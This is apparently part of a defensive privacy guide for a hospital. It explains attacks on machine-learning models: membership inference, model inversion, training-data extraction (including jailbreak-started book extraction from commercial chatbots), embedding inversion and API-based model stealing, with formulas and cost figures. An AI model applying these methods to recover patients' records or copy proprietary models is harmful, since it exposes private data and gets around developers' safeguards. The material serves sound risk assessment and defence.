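Suppose the target gives the correct answer a probability of 98.2%, which is a score of 4. For an unusual record, shadow models trained with the record have an average score of 4, those trained without it average 2, and both variances are 1. Λ is then 1 / e⁻², or about 7.4, which is fairly good evidence of membership. For a routine record, the averages are 4.5 and 4, so the same confidence gives a Λ of about 0.88, which is slight evidence against membership, although a fixed limit on confidence would have treated the two records alike.

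LiRA takes a lot of computation: Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their datasets. A less demanding "offline" version uses only models trained without the record, which the attacker trains before choosing whom to target. The attacker then checks whether the target model's confidence on that record is suspiciously high for a non-member. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes LiRA as the black-box attack widely regarded as best when false accusations must be very rare.

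### Few false positives matter more than average accuracy

The true positive rate is the share of members that a test correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, rather than average accuracy.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone. Average accuracy also hides differences between real attacks. On a standard set of small photos, the paper's own attack, LiRA, was only slightly more accurate than the shadow-model attack from 2016 (63.8% compared with 59.6%).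 At a false positive rate of 0.1%, however, LiRA found 8.4% of the training photos and the older attack found 0.3%.

How much a positive result means also depends on the base rate, the share of members among the people the attacker is checking. If π is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged person is a member is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100, or 1%, are members:

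| | Cautious test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 5% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 40% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members | 52.5% | 60% |
| Members flagged | 5 | 60 |
| Non-members flagged | about 10 | 3,960 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a member | about 34% | about 1.5% |

The loose test has higher accuracy but is nearly useless. Of the people the cautious test flags, 34% are members of the training set, which may be enough for an insurer or an employer to act on.

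Attackers can also use what they already know to raise the base rate. If they check only people who live near the hospital and had an operation last year, perhaps 10% are members. About 85% of the people flagged by the cautious test are then members.

### Large language models and the problem with dates

Language models have proved hard to attack this way, at least for their original training data (pretraining data). *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested five common attacks on the open Pythia models, and most did little better than chance. Developers train such models on enormous collections and show them most texts only about once, so each text has little effect on the model. Texts also overlap, and a news report that was not in the collection may share whole sentences with one that was, so it isn't always clear what "member" should mean.

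Other researchers had reported much better results, but in many of their tests, members and non-members could be told apart without using the model. The benchmark WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after 2023, so an attack can separate the two groups by the year a page is about. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple classifiers that never queried the target model beat the best published attacks on all eight published test sets it examined.

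Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the weak results came from weak attacks. They trained over 4,000 models to run LiRA properly, with members and non-members drawn at random from the same web texts. They report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 128 reference models (their term for shadow models) and one pass through the training data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and didn't rise steadily with model size. Repetition mattered more, and showing the data to a model of 140 million parameters ten times raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

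Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to an ideal test in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, after replacing some passages in the data with new documents. They had matched the new documents in pairs by subject, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of each pair went in. They used the developer's own version of the model for comparison, which was a closer reference than any real attacker would have because its training differed only in the replaced passages.

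*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on larger models from the same family. The best attack that needs no labelled examples was one of the simplest. It compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far ordinary file compression can shrink it.

| Test | Size of target | Reference available to the attacker | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | 10 million to 1 billion | 128 models | 0.547 to 0.699 |
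| Shi and colleagues, best attack | 1 to 32 billion | None | 0.68 on average |
| Banaei and colleagues, best attack | 1 billion | None | 0.566 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | An earlier published version | 0.603 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | One model retrained on the same data | 0.745 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | The almost identical model | 0.767 |

The two results without a reference model, 0.68 and 0.566, conflict less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members by date, quality and vocabulary but not by difficulty, so their best attack may have partly measured how easy each text was. Their average also includes curated mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other material.

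Even an AUC of 0.767 wasn't enough to say with confidence whether a particular document was in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, Banaei and colleagues identified 3.8% of members. If 5% of the candidates were members, only 17% of the flagged documents would actually be members. A refined score raised the share of members identified to 8.8%.

Three of their other findings are less reassuring for a hospital:

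- Detection was much better for short, formulaic texts. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test found 52% of posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Discharge letters are short and formulaic too.
- Repeated documents stood out. The share of papers found rose from 6% after one appearance in the data to 79% after eight, although the figure for eight rests on only about 100 pairs.
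- Groups of documents were far easier to detect than single ones. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of showing that the group had been in the training data.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when the attacker tests many documents together. Copyright holders with thousands of articles benefit most from this, but a patient with a long illness may also have a dozen letters in the training data.

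### Fine-tuned models leak much more

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset, so each text leaves a stronger trace in the model. The attacker may also be able to use the published model from before fine-tuning as a very good, ready-made reference.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use both facts. Their attack runs the text through the fine-tuned model and the original, and looks only at the places where the fine-tuned model's first guess for the next token is wrong. Where the model already guesses correctly, training changes little. Where it is wrong, training on that text pushes up the probability of the correct token, even if another token stays ahead. The attacker adds up all the increases in log-probability at these places (P) and all the decreases (N), and divides:

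EZ = P / N

If the increases in a letter add up to 12 and the decreases to 4, the score is 12/4 = 3. A high score suggests that the letter was in the training data. The attacker doesn't have to train any models.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on news articles. The attack identified 99.0% of the members (the articles used in fine-tuning) at a false positive rate of 1%, and 98.1% at a rate of 0.1%. At the lower rate, if 1% of the candidate texts were members, about 91% of the flagged texts would be members.

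The attack's success depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA, which needs less computation, leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. On the same model and articles, the attack found 17.6% of members with LoRA and 99.0% with full fine-tuning, again at a false positive rate of 1%. LoRA isn't dependable protection, though, since the attack found 46.7% of the members in a LoRA version of Llama-2 on a different collection of news texts.

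Most of these tests used 10,000 members, and the attack weakened only gradually as the researchers increased the number to 250,000. The hospital's 40,000 letters are well within that range. But the attacker has to see the probability of every token, and the hospital's assistant shows only finished letters, so patients can't run this attack through the normal interface. An engineer with a copy of the weights can run it.

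### Documents in the retrieval store

Documents in a retrieval store aren't training data, but researchers also use the term "membership inference" for finding out whether a store contains a particular document. *E-MIA* (2026) points out that a system's answers can reveal this even if they never quote the document, because they depend on what the search finds.

*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes an attack that tests whether a document is in a system's retrieval database. The attacker asks ordinary-looking questions that the system can answer only if it has the document. Thirty questions were enough to tell, at a cost of less than two cents per document. Simple detectors flagged the prompts of earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as these questions.

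In the hospital, a successful attack would show that someone has a current patient file. The patient version searches only the logged-in patient's own file, so it offers no way to ask about anyone else. The staff version is more exposed if, for example, it uses psychiatric files to answer questions from a receptionist who has no access to those files.

*Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that looks for queries that closely resemble exactly one stored document and hides that document from the model. This suits a general knowledge base, but doctors normally ask about one patient at a time, so the filter might block much of their ordinary work. Enforcing each employee's access rights in the search software suits them better.

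### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result of a computation. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including a record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Smaller values of ε mean stronger protection. Developers usually enforce this limit by capping each training example's influence on each weight update and then adding random noise.

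Differential privacy limits every membership test, including future ones. The true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. For ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives finds at most 0.74% of members. An attacker who initially sees a 1% chance that a person's data was used can raise that estimate to at most about 7%. For ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing at that false positive rate, though the model may still resist known attacks well.

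Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), an open model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, at ε of at most 2. Its developers found no memorised training text in their tests. The protection lowered its benchmark scores. It answered 11.2% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model without the protection. The developers judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

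A hospital would more likely apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which is cheaper but leaves the original training data unprotected. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 sorted news by topic with 90.1% accuracy after normal fine-tuning and 77.1% with ε = 8. On a harder task, judging how two sentences relate, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 48.3%. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 lowered accuracy by only about two more points on either task, so most of the loss came from using differential privacy at all.

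Factual errors are a particular worry in medicine. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same subjects. An automatic checker rated 37.7% of its claims about AI topics as correct after normal fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The models trained with differential privacy made things up where they had failed to learn the facts, rather than leaving them out.

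This experiment tested facts that a model must recall from training. The hospital's assistant takes its facts from the patient's file and needs fine-tuning mainly for tone and layout, so it might lose less. The hospital would have to test this on its own letters, including how often the assistant miscopies a dose.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a passage of 1,024 tokens, and each repeat of a passage counts as another record. If the hospital protects each letter with ε = 2, a patient with three letters has a combined ε of 6, and the factor rises from 7.4 to about 400. Treating all of a patient's letters as one record avoids this increase but usually requires more noise.

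### Rating the risk in the hospital's DPIA

In the CNIL's terms, successful membership inference is illegitimate access to personal data. Its severity depends on what being in the training data reveals about a person. For the model fine-tuned on 40,000 letters from all wards, severity is fairly low, since many people in the area have been to the hospital at some point. It would be high for a model fine-tuned only on letters from the addiction clinic, so the hospital should rate the two models separately even if they run on the same software.

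Membership inference is more likely to succeed when the training dataset is small, because the model may go through the data many times and each text has more influence on the result. Specialised clinics tend to have few patients, so the models trained on the most sensitive data are often also the easiest to attack.

The attacker must also calibrate the test by setting a threshold that separates members from non-members, which takes a suitable reference model and similar letters that were not in the training data. Without such letters, an attacker can easily conclude that a letter was in the training data when the model has only learned that type of text. When Banaei and colleagues added scientific papers to the training data, other papers that the model had never processed also became more predictable to it, and this effect was larger than the effect of membership itself. A curious patient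 has no comparison letters, but a former employee or a neighbouring hospital that uses the same templates might.

The hospital can reduce the risk with little effort by removing duplicate letters, making fewer passes over the data, using LoRA, keeping token probabilities out of the interface and guarding the weights as closely as the letters. Fewer passes help but don't remove the risk. In one of the tests by Ilić and colleagues, the attack found 90.2% of members after three passes and still found 54.1% after one.

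The hospital can also measure the leak, using better information than any attacker has. Before the next round of fine-tuning, it could set aside 5,000 letters at random, then run the strongest available attack on these and on 5,000 letters it did use. Choosing them at random avoids the problem with dates. The sample size also matters, because at a false positive rate of 0.1% the attack's threshold depends on just five of the 5,000 unused letters, and with only 500 the hospital couldn't measure that rate.

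## Model inversion and training data extraction: recovering the data itself

Unlike membership inference, model inversion and training data extraction give an attacker content that they didn't have before.

Model inversion and training data extraction produce quite different results, although the CNIL dossier treats them as one attack. The dossier defines inversion as obtaining an average picture of each class that a model has learned, and gives "data extraction" as another name for it. Inversion produces an input that the model strongly associates with a category, and this input may not match any training record. Extraction makes a generative model repeat a memorised record, word for word or nearly so. For the hospital, inversion might produce a typical letter about a hip operation, while extraction might reproduce Mrs Martin's letter.

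### Reconstructing a face from a classifier

The first inversion attack, from 2014, targeted a model for choosing doses of a blood thinner. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Secret Revealer* that the attacker knew the model, its output for a patient and some harmless facts about that patient, and inferred the patient's genetic markers by finding the values that best fit this information. Because the attack relies on a general link between genes and doses, it could also work on a patient whose data was never used in training.

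A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed faces from a face recognition system that returns a name and a confidence score for each photo. The attacker picks a name and repeatedly changes an image to raise the confidence score for that name. The resulting face was blurry, but people matched it to the right person far more often than by guessing.

This method fails on deep networks. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on three of them, a separate face recognition network did not identify the right person in any of the reconstructions. The reconstructions showed only meaningless patterns, but the target networks still assigned them to the right person, so the attack had produced evasion inputs instead of faces.

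Zhang and colleagues solved this by restricting the search to realistic pictures. They first trained two networks on public photos of other people. One, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into a face. The other, the discriminator D, scores how real a picture looks. The attacker then searches for the z that makes this sum as small as possible:

−D(G(z)) − λ log C(G(z))

C is the probability that the target network assigns to the chosen person. λ controls how much that probability counts, and the researchers set it to 100. The first term penalises unrealistic pictures, and the second penalises pictures of the wrong person.

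The researchers attacked networks trained on 30,000 photos of 1,000 people. For the best network, the separate judge's top match was the right person for 46% of the reconstructions, and the right person was among its top five matches for 76%. The older attack's rates were 0% and 1%. If the attacker also had a photo with the middle of the face covered, the success rate rose to 82%, but filling in the covered area without using the target network gave 34%.

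They also attacked a network that detects diseases in chest X-rays, and a separate classifier found the right disease in 71% of the reconstructions. Each class in that test was a disease, so a typical picture of one doesn't identify a patient. In face recognition, each class is a person, so even an average picture is personal data. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, later produced more varied examples of each class for both faces and chest X-rays. More varied examples represent a class better, but they don't show that any one picture matches a real patient's X-ray.

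Inversion is hard to prevent without making the model worse. Zhang and colleagues proved, under their assumptions, that the more a model's predictions depend on a sensitive feature, the better an attacker can infer that feature. Differential privacy hardly helped in their tests on handwritten digits, because it hides whether a single record was used but doesn't hide what a whole class looks like.

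Model inversion needs the target's weights, and the hospital's filters have only classes such as "allowed" and "blocked", so it is a minor risk for the letter assistant. The risk would be serious if the hospital used a face recognition model for staff logins and someone stole that model.

### A planted secret and the exposure score

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed how to measure memorisation in a generative model. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number.

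To turn this into a test, developers plant a random secret, called a canary, in the training data. After training, they compare the probability the model gives to the canary with the probability it gives to every other secret of the same form. If R is the set of all possible secrets and the canary has a certain rank in the list, from most to least likely, then

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Suppose the hospital plants a letter with an invented six-digit patient number in the training data. There are a million possible numbers, so the highest exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20. If the planted number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10, and an attacker who tries the most likely numbers first finds it on the 1,000th guess. If it ranks first, anyone who can see the model's probabilities can find it on the first guess.

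Carlini and colleagues planted a nine-digit number once in a model's training data, and it ranked first among the billion possibilities. Their search method found it with about 100,000 queries. They then looked for real secrets in models trained on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails a regulator had published. They extracted three of ten credit card and social security numbers.

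The CNIL describes this experiment misleadingly. It introduces GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and then says that the researchers extracted card numbers from "such a model". They actually used LSTMs, an older type of network, and published the first version of their paper two years before GPT-3 came out. The model with the planted social security number had about 600,000 parameters.

The experiment shows that a model can memorise a secret without having room for all of its training data. The researchers could still extract the planted number after compressing the small model to about 0.6 megabytes, roughly a third of the size of the compressed news texts. Because they planted the number and tested a small model, the result doesn't show that GPT-3 leaked anyone's card number.

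### Asking many times

Generative models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. If a model completes a memorised passage correctly with probability q each time, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose someone types the first lines of a patient's letter and q is 0.001, meaning that the real continuation appears once in a thousand answers on average. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of succeeding at least once is 63% after 1,000 attempts and about 95% after 3,000.

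Such small probabilities are normal even for memorised text, because q is the product of the token probabilities. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, it generates the whole passage only 0.5% of the time.

Developers have often tested for memorisation with a single "greedy" output, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can miss memorised text. In one example, the greedy output matched a training text for 36 tokens, but the correct next token was only the second most likely, so the output diverged from the text and never returned to it. With random sampling, the same model produced the entire passage 16.2% of the time, so 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

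They tested 10,000 Enron emails on Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens of 1.3% of the emails. With enough random samples, this rose to 9.04%. Emails the model had not been trained on almost never appeared, even after tens of thousands of attempts, so the extra matches were very unlikely to be coincidences.

Greedy output can also overstate the risk from someone who asks only once or twice. For the same model, an attacker who wanted at least an even chance of extracting each email needed about 17 samples to match the greedy result. A limit on queries therefore helps. Under the quota of 20,000 tokens an hour from the section on denial of service, 3,000 samples of 50 tokens each would take seven and a half hours, which gives the hospital time to notice the attack.

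*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to models that fill in the tokens of a text in an order other than left to right.

### From fragments of GPT-2 to whole books

Early studies of large models found fragments of training text in their output. The CNIL reports a 2020 finding that at least 0.1% of the texts generated by GPT-2 contained long passages copied from a training document. In 2023, researchers used a simple repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT output training text unrelated to the prompt. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest exact passage was slightly over 4,000 characters.

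Later researchers asked how much of a particular work a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%.

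Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. About 43% of the Harry Potter book was in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. Given just the first few words, it could generate almost the whole book. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel.

Such differences don't show up in an average. Across the whole book collection, only about 0.6% of random passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. If a supplier told the hospital that its fine-tuned model reproduces 0.6% of the training letters, that could mean 240 complete letters out of 40,000, perhaps mostly from long-term patients whose letters repeat the same history.

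Ahmed and colleagues moved on to commercial models with safeguards, which they tested in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their best runs for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation run | Jailbreak needed to start |
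|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words. The table isn't a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and didn't try to extract as much text as possible. It also shows an extreme case, since most of their runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and they recovered nothing from a novel published after the models were trained. All four models now have successors, which may leak more or less.

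Harry Potter is also a poor proxy for a discharge letter, because quotations and copies of the book appear all over the internet, while the letter may exist only in the hospital's archive. Still, the result shows that a commercial model's safeguards don't reliably prevent the extraction of memorised text, and that extracting it can cost very little.

### What makes a model memorise

Repetition in the training data has the clearest effect on how easily text can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers that occurred more often in Pythia's training data were easier to extract. Carlini and colleagues planted a sentence in a translation model's training data, and the model fully memorised it once the data contained four copies.

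Larger models generally memorise more. On the Enron emails, the greedy extraction rate rose from 0.76% for the Pythia model with one billion parameters to 3.07% for the one with 12 billion. But by one measure, Pythia 12B had memorised more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The risk of extraction also depends on how rare a text is within the training data, which is why fine-tuning deserves more concern than the original training. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which had learned from billions of word sequences. A secret that occurred once in a billion left no measurable trace. Even 10,000 copies raised the exposure only to 10, too low for extraction. The hospital's collection of letters is far smaller, and repeated training passes increase exposure further. In one experiment with the small news model, a planted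 number's exposure rose from 3 after the first pass to 8 after the third.

Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation began in the first pass through the training data and peaked at about the time when the model performed best on new text, so developers can't prevent it simply by stopping before the model trains for too long. Two common techniques against overfitting, weight decay and dropout, didn't prevent it either. But two of their models with nearly the same accuracy memorised very different amounts, which suggests that other training choices can make a big difference. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write letters can therefore compare several methods and choose one that leaks less without making the letters worse.

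Extraction also depends on what the attacker already knows. Cooper and colleagues extracted more of a book when they gave the model more of the text before each passage, though they failed to extract many passages even with 800 tokens. A stranger knows only the hospital's standard opening, which thousands of letters share, but a former partner with an old letter from the same course of treatment can give the model a much better prompt.

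### Rebuilding text from stored embeddings

The hospital's retrieval store holds embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect the content of each passage of a patient file. This makes them useful to a thief, even though they look like anonymous data because nobody can read them.

In embedding inversion, the attacker tries to turn the stolen list of numbers back into text. With access to the same embedding model, the attacker can embed a guess, measure how close the result is to the stolen list, and improve the guess. An attacker can also train a model to recover the text, using any large collection of texts and their embeddings, without needing patient data.

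An embedding can hold a lot of detail. One made of 1,000 numbers at four bytes each takes up 4,000 bytes, while a 100-word passage needs only about 600. That doesn't prove that every word survives, and longer passages should be harder to rebuild. But an attacker may not need every word. Someone who already suspects one of three diagnoses can write three versions of a sentence and check which one best matches the embedding.

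Many retrieval stores keep the original passages next to the embeddings, so a thief who copies the whole store does not need inversion. Inversion matters most where the hospital assumes embeddings are harmless and keeps or shares them without the passages, for example in a backup or with an outside search provider. Embeddings need the same access controls and deletion dates as the files they came from.

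### Removing duplicates, blocking copies and unlearning

Deduplication removes repeated texts before training. It takes few resources and addresses the best-established cause of memorisation, but a model can memorise text that appears only once, as it did with a nine-digit number that Carlini and colleagues planted in the training data. Passages can also remain in other documents. Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of a copyrighted book from Phi 4, although its training data didn't include whole copyrighted books. The passages were famous quotations, including Bible verses, that the model had probably learned elsewhere. Similarly, a diagnosis in one discharge letter may reappear in the next three, and a program that looks only for identical letters won't remove it.

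Removing names and numbers before training helps for the same reason and has similar gaps. Carlini and colleagues recommend it as good practice but warn that lists of forbidden patterns miss data that contains typing errors or is in an unfamiliar format. Such lists also miss a rare diagnosis that identifies a patient.

Output matching compares each answer with the training data and blocks copies. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Pro had such a safeguard against reciting copyrighted text. It stopped some of the early attempts by Ahmed and colleagues, but changing ordinary settings was then enough to get most of a book. Exact matching also misses reworded text. Much of the text GPT-4.1 produced in the study repeated the books' characters and plots without copying their wording. A novelist might accept that, but a reworded diagnosis violates a patient's privacy as much as an exact copy does.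 The filter also needs a copy of the 40,000 letters, or at least a searchable version, which the hospital then has to protect as well.

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as though certain records had never been in its training data. The hospital would then not have to repeat fine-tuning whenever it has to remove a patient's letter. It is hard to show that unlearning has worked, because a model can stop producing a text that it still holds. GPT-4.1 refused to continue Harry Potter after the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues found more memorised text in the model when they started from other points in the books. A check of an unlearned model can likewise miss a letter if it uses only a single greedy output, or if it prompts with a short opening when a longer one would still reproduce the letter.

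Differential privacy during training is a better-founded defence against extraction than any of these. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, it reduced the exposure of a planted secret from 31 to about 3 or less, with some loss of model quality.

### Extraction in the hospital's DPIA

Extraction gives illegitimate access to the contents of a letter, so it is more severe than membership inference on the same model. The hospital should rate its severity by the most sensitive letters in the training data, such as those from psychiatry, not by the average letter. The search restriction in the patient version does not prevent extraction, because memorised letters come from the model's weights. If an answer repeats another person's current file, the leak comes from the retrieval store and needs different measures, which the section on theft from running systems covers.

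Fine-tuning also makes erasure difficult. If a patient successfully asks the hospital to delete a letter, staff can remove it from the archive, the retrieval store and eventually the backups, but this doesn't change the model's weights. The dependable remedy is to take the model from before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without that letter. The hospital can realistically do this because its fine-tuning collection is fairly small, provided it has kept the earlier model and a list of the letters it used. It can't redo the outside company's original training. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 gives guidance on whether the weights themselves legally count as personal data.

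For likelihood, the hospital can run its own tests before launch. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) adapts planted secrets to fine-tuning. It looks for the secret in generated answers and also compares probabilities, which can reveal slight memorisation that the answers don't show. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy tests, includes extraction by repeated sampling. The DPIA should record:

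- the exposure of invented patients' details, planted once, twice, four times and eight times in a test run with the same fine-tuning settings;
- the value of q for real training letters, with the length of the opening, the sampling settings and the number of attempts that an attacker could realistically make;
- the results for the worst letters and for patients with many letters, as well as the average;
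- the same measurements on letters that the hospital kept out of training, because any model that has learned the template will reproduce standard advice about driving or wound care;
- answers that reveal a patient's diagnosis in other words;
- separate results for the model alone and for the complete system with its filters and quotas.

With access to the weights, the hospital can calculate q for a letter in one pass by multiplying the token probabilities. If the supplier's interface hides these probabilities, the hospital has to estimate q by sampling outputs, and a test with no hits does not rule out extraction. After 3,000 failed attempts on a letter, q could still be as high as about 0.001, and an attacker who made another 3,000 attempts might well succeed.

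## Model extraction: copying the model through its answers

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. The target is the model, not the records used to train it. Some attackers want the exact parameters, so that their copy gives the same output as the original for every input. Others only want a model that does the same job about as well, even if its parameters differ. Still others want design details that a company keeps secret, such as the model's size.

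How realistic the attack is depends mostly on whether the attacker wants the model's exact parameters or an imitation of its behaviour. Exact parameters are easy to recover for small classifiers, but no known method recovers all the parameters of a large language model from its answers. Imitating a language model's behaviour is a routine industrial technique and the subject of a dispute between the United States and China.

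### Solving for the weights of a small model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. Such a model returns a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

x is a list of d input values, w is a list of d weights, and b is one more number, the bias. The expression w·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The attacker chooses x and sees p, but doesn't know w or b. Rearranging the formula gives

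w·x + b = log(p / (1 − p))

Each query therefore produces one simple equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose the hospital puts a small calculator on its website that estimates a patient's chance of readmission from whether the patient lives alone (1 or 0) and the number of earlier stays. With both inputs at 0, the calculator returns 11.9%. The right-hand side of the equation is −2, so b is −2. For someone who lives alone and has no earlier stays, it returns 26.9%, which gives −1, so the first weight is 1. For someone with one earlier stay who doesn't live alone, it returns 18.2%, which gives −1.5, so the second weight is 0.5. After three queries, the attacker has the whole model and can work out without another query that a patient who lives alone and has three earlier stays gets 62.2%.

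Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to extract models trained on public datasets. The attack would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform. The amount of training data made no difference because the attacker solves for the model's weights, not the training records.

The approach also worked on a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, although the equations are harder to solve. With 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. At the same rate, copying a language model with seven billion parameters would take 35 billion queries, if the method worked on it at all.

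The obvious defence is to return only the answer, without the probability. Against this defence, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model their copies still matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs. A model as small as the readmission calculator takes so few queries to copy that an attacker could still manage 100 times as many.

### Working out a language model's size from its scores

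Language models take text instead of numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly, and they contain components that the older methods can't handle. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore went after the last layer only, which works like this:

z = W · h(x)

x is the prompt, and h(x) is the list of numbers that the model has computed from it by the time it reaches the last layer. The length of that list is the model's hidden size, k. W is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, z, holds a score for every token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities.

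GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and it gives each one a score. A language model computes these scores from only k numbers, where k is typically a few thousand.

Suppose k were 2. The scores for any prompt would then be a mixture of the two columns of W. Once the attacker had the scores for two different prompts, the scores for a third would be a mixture of those two lists, such as twice the first minus half the second. The rank of a set of lists is the size of the largest group in which no list is a mixture of the others. As the attacker collects scores from more prompts, the rank rises with each one until it reaches k, where it stops.

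In practice, no list is an exact mixture because of rounding errors, so the researchers looked for the point where new prompts suddenly added almost nothing. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, this method gave 2,047. The same stack of scores also gives W, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

No commercial service returned all 100,000 scores. OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, the two features allowed the researchers to bring any token into the top five and calculate its original score. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five models, and afterwards confirmed that every size they had found was correct. The results for four of them were:

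| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

Withholding the sizes achieved little, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had found the same weakness independently, and they published an estimated size of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

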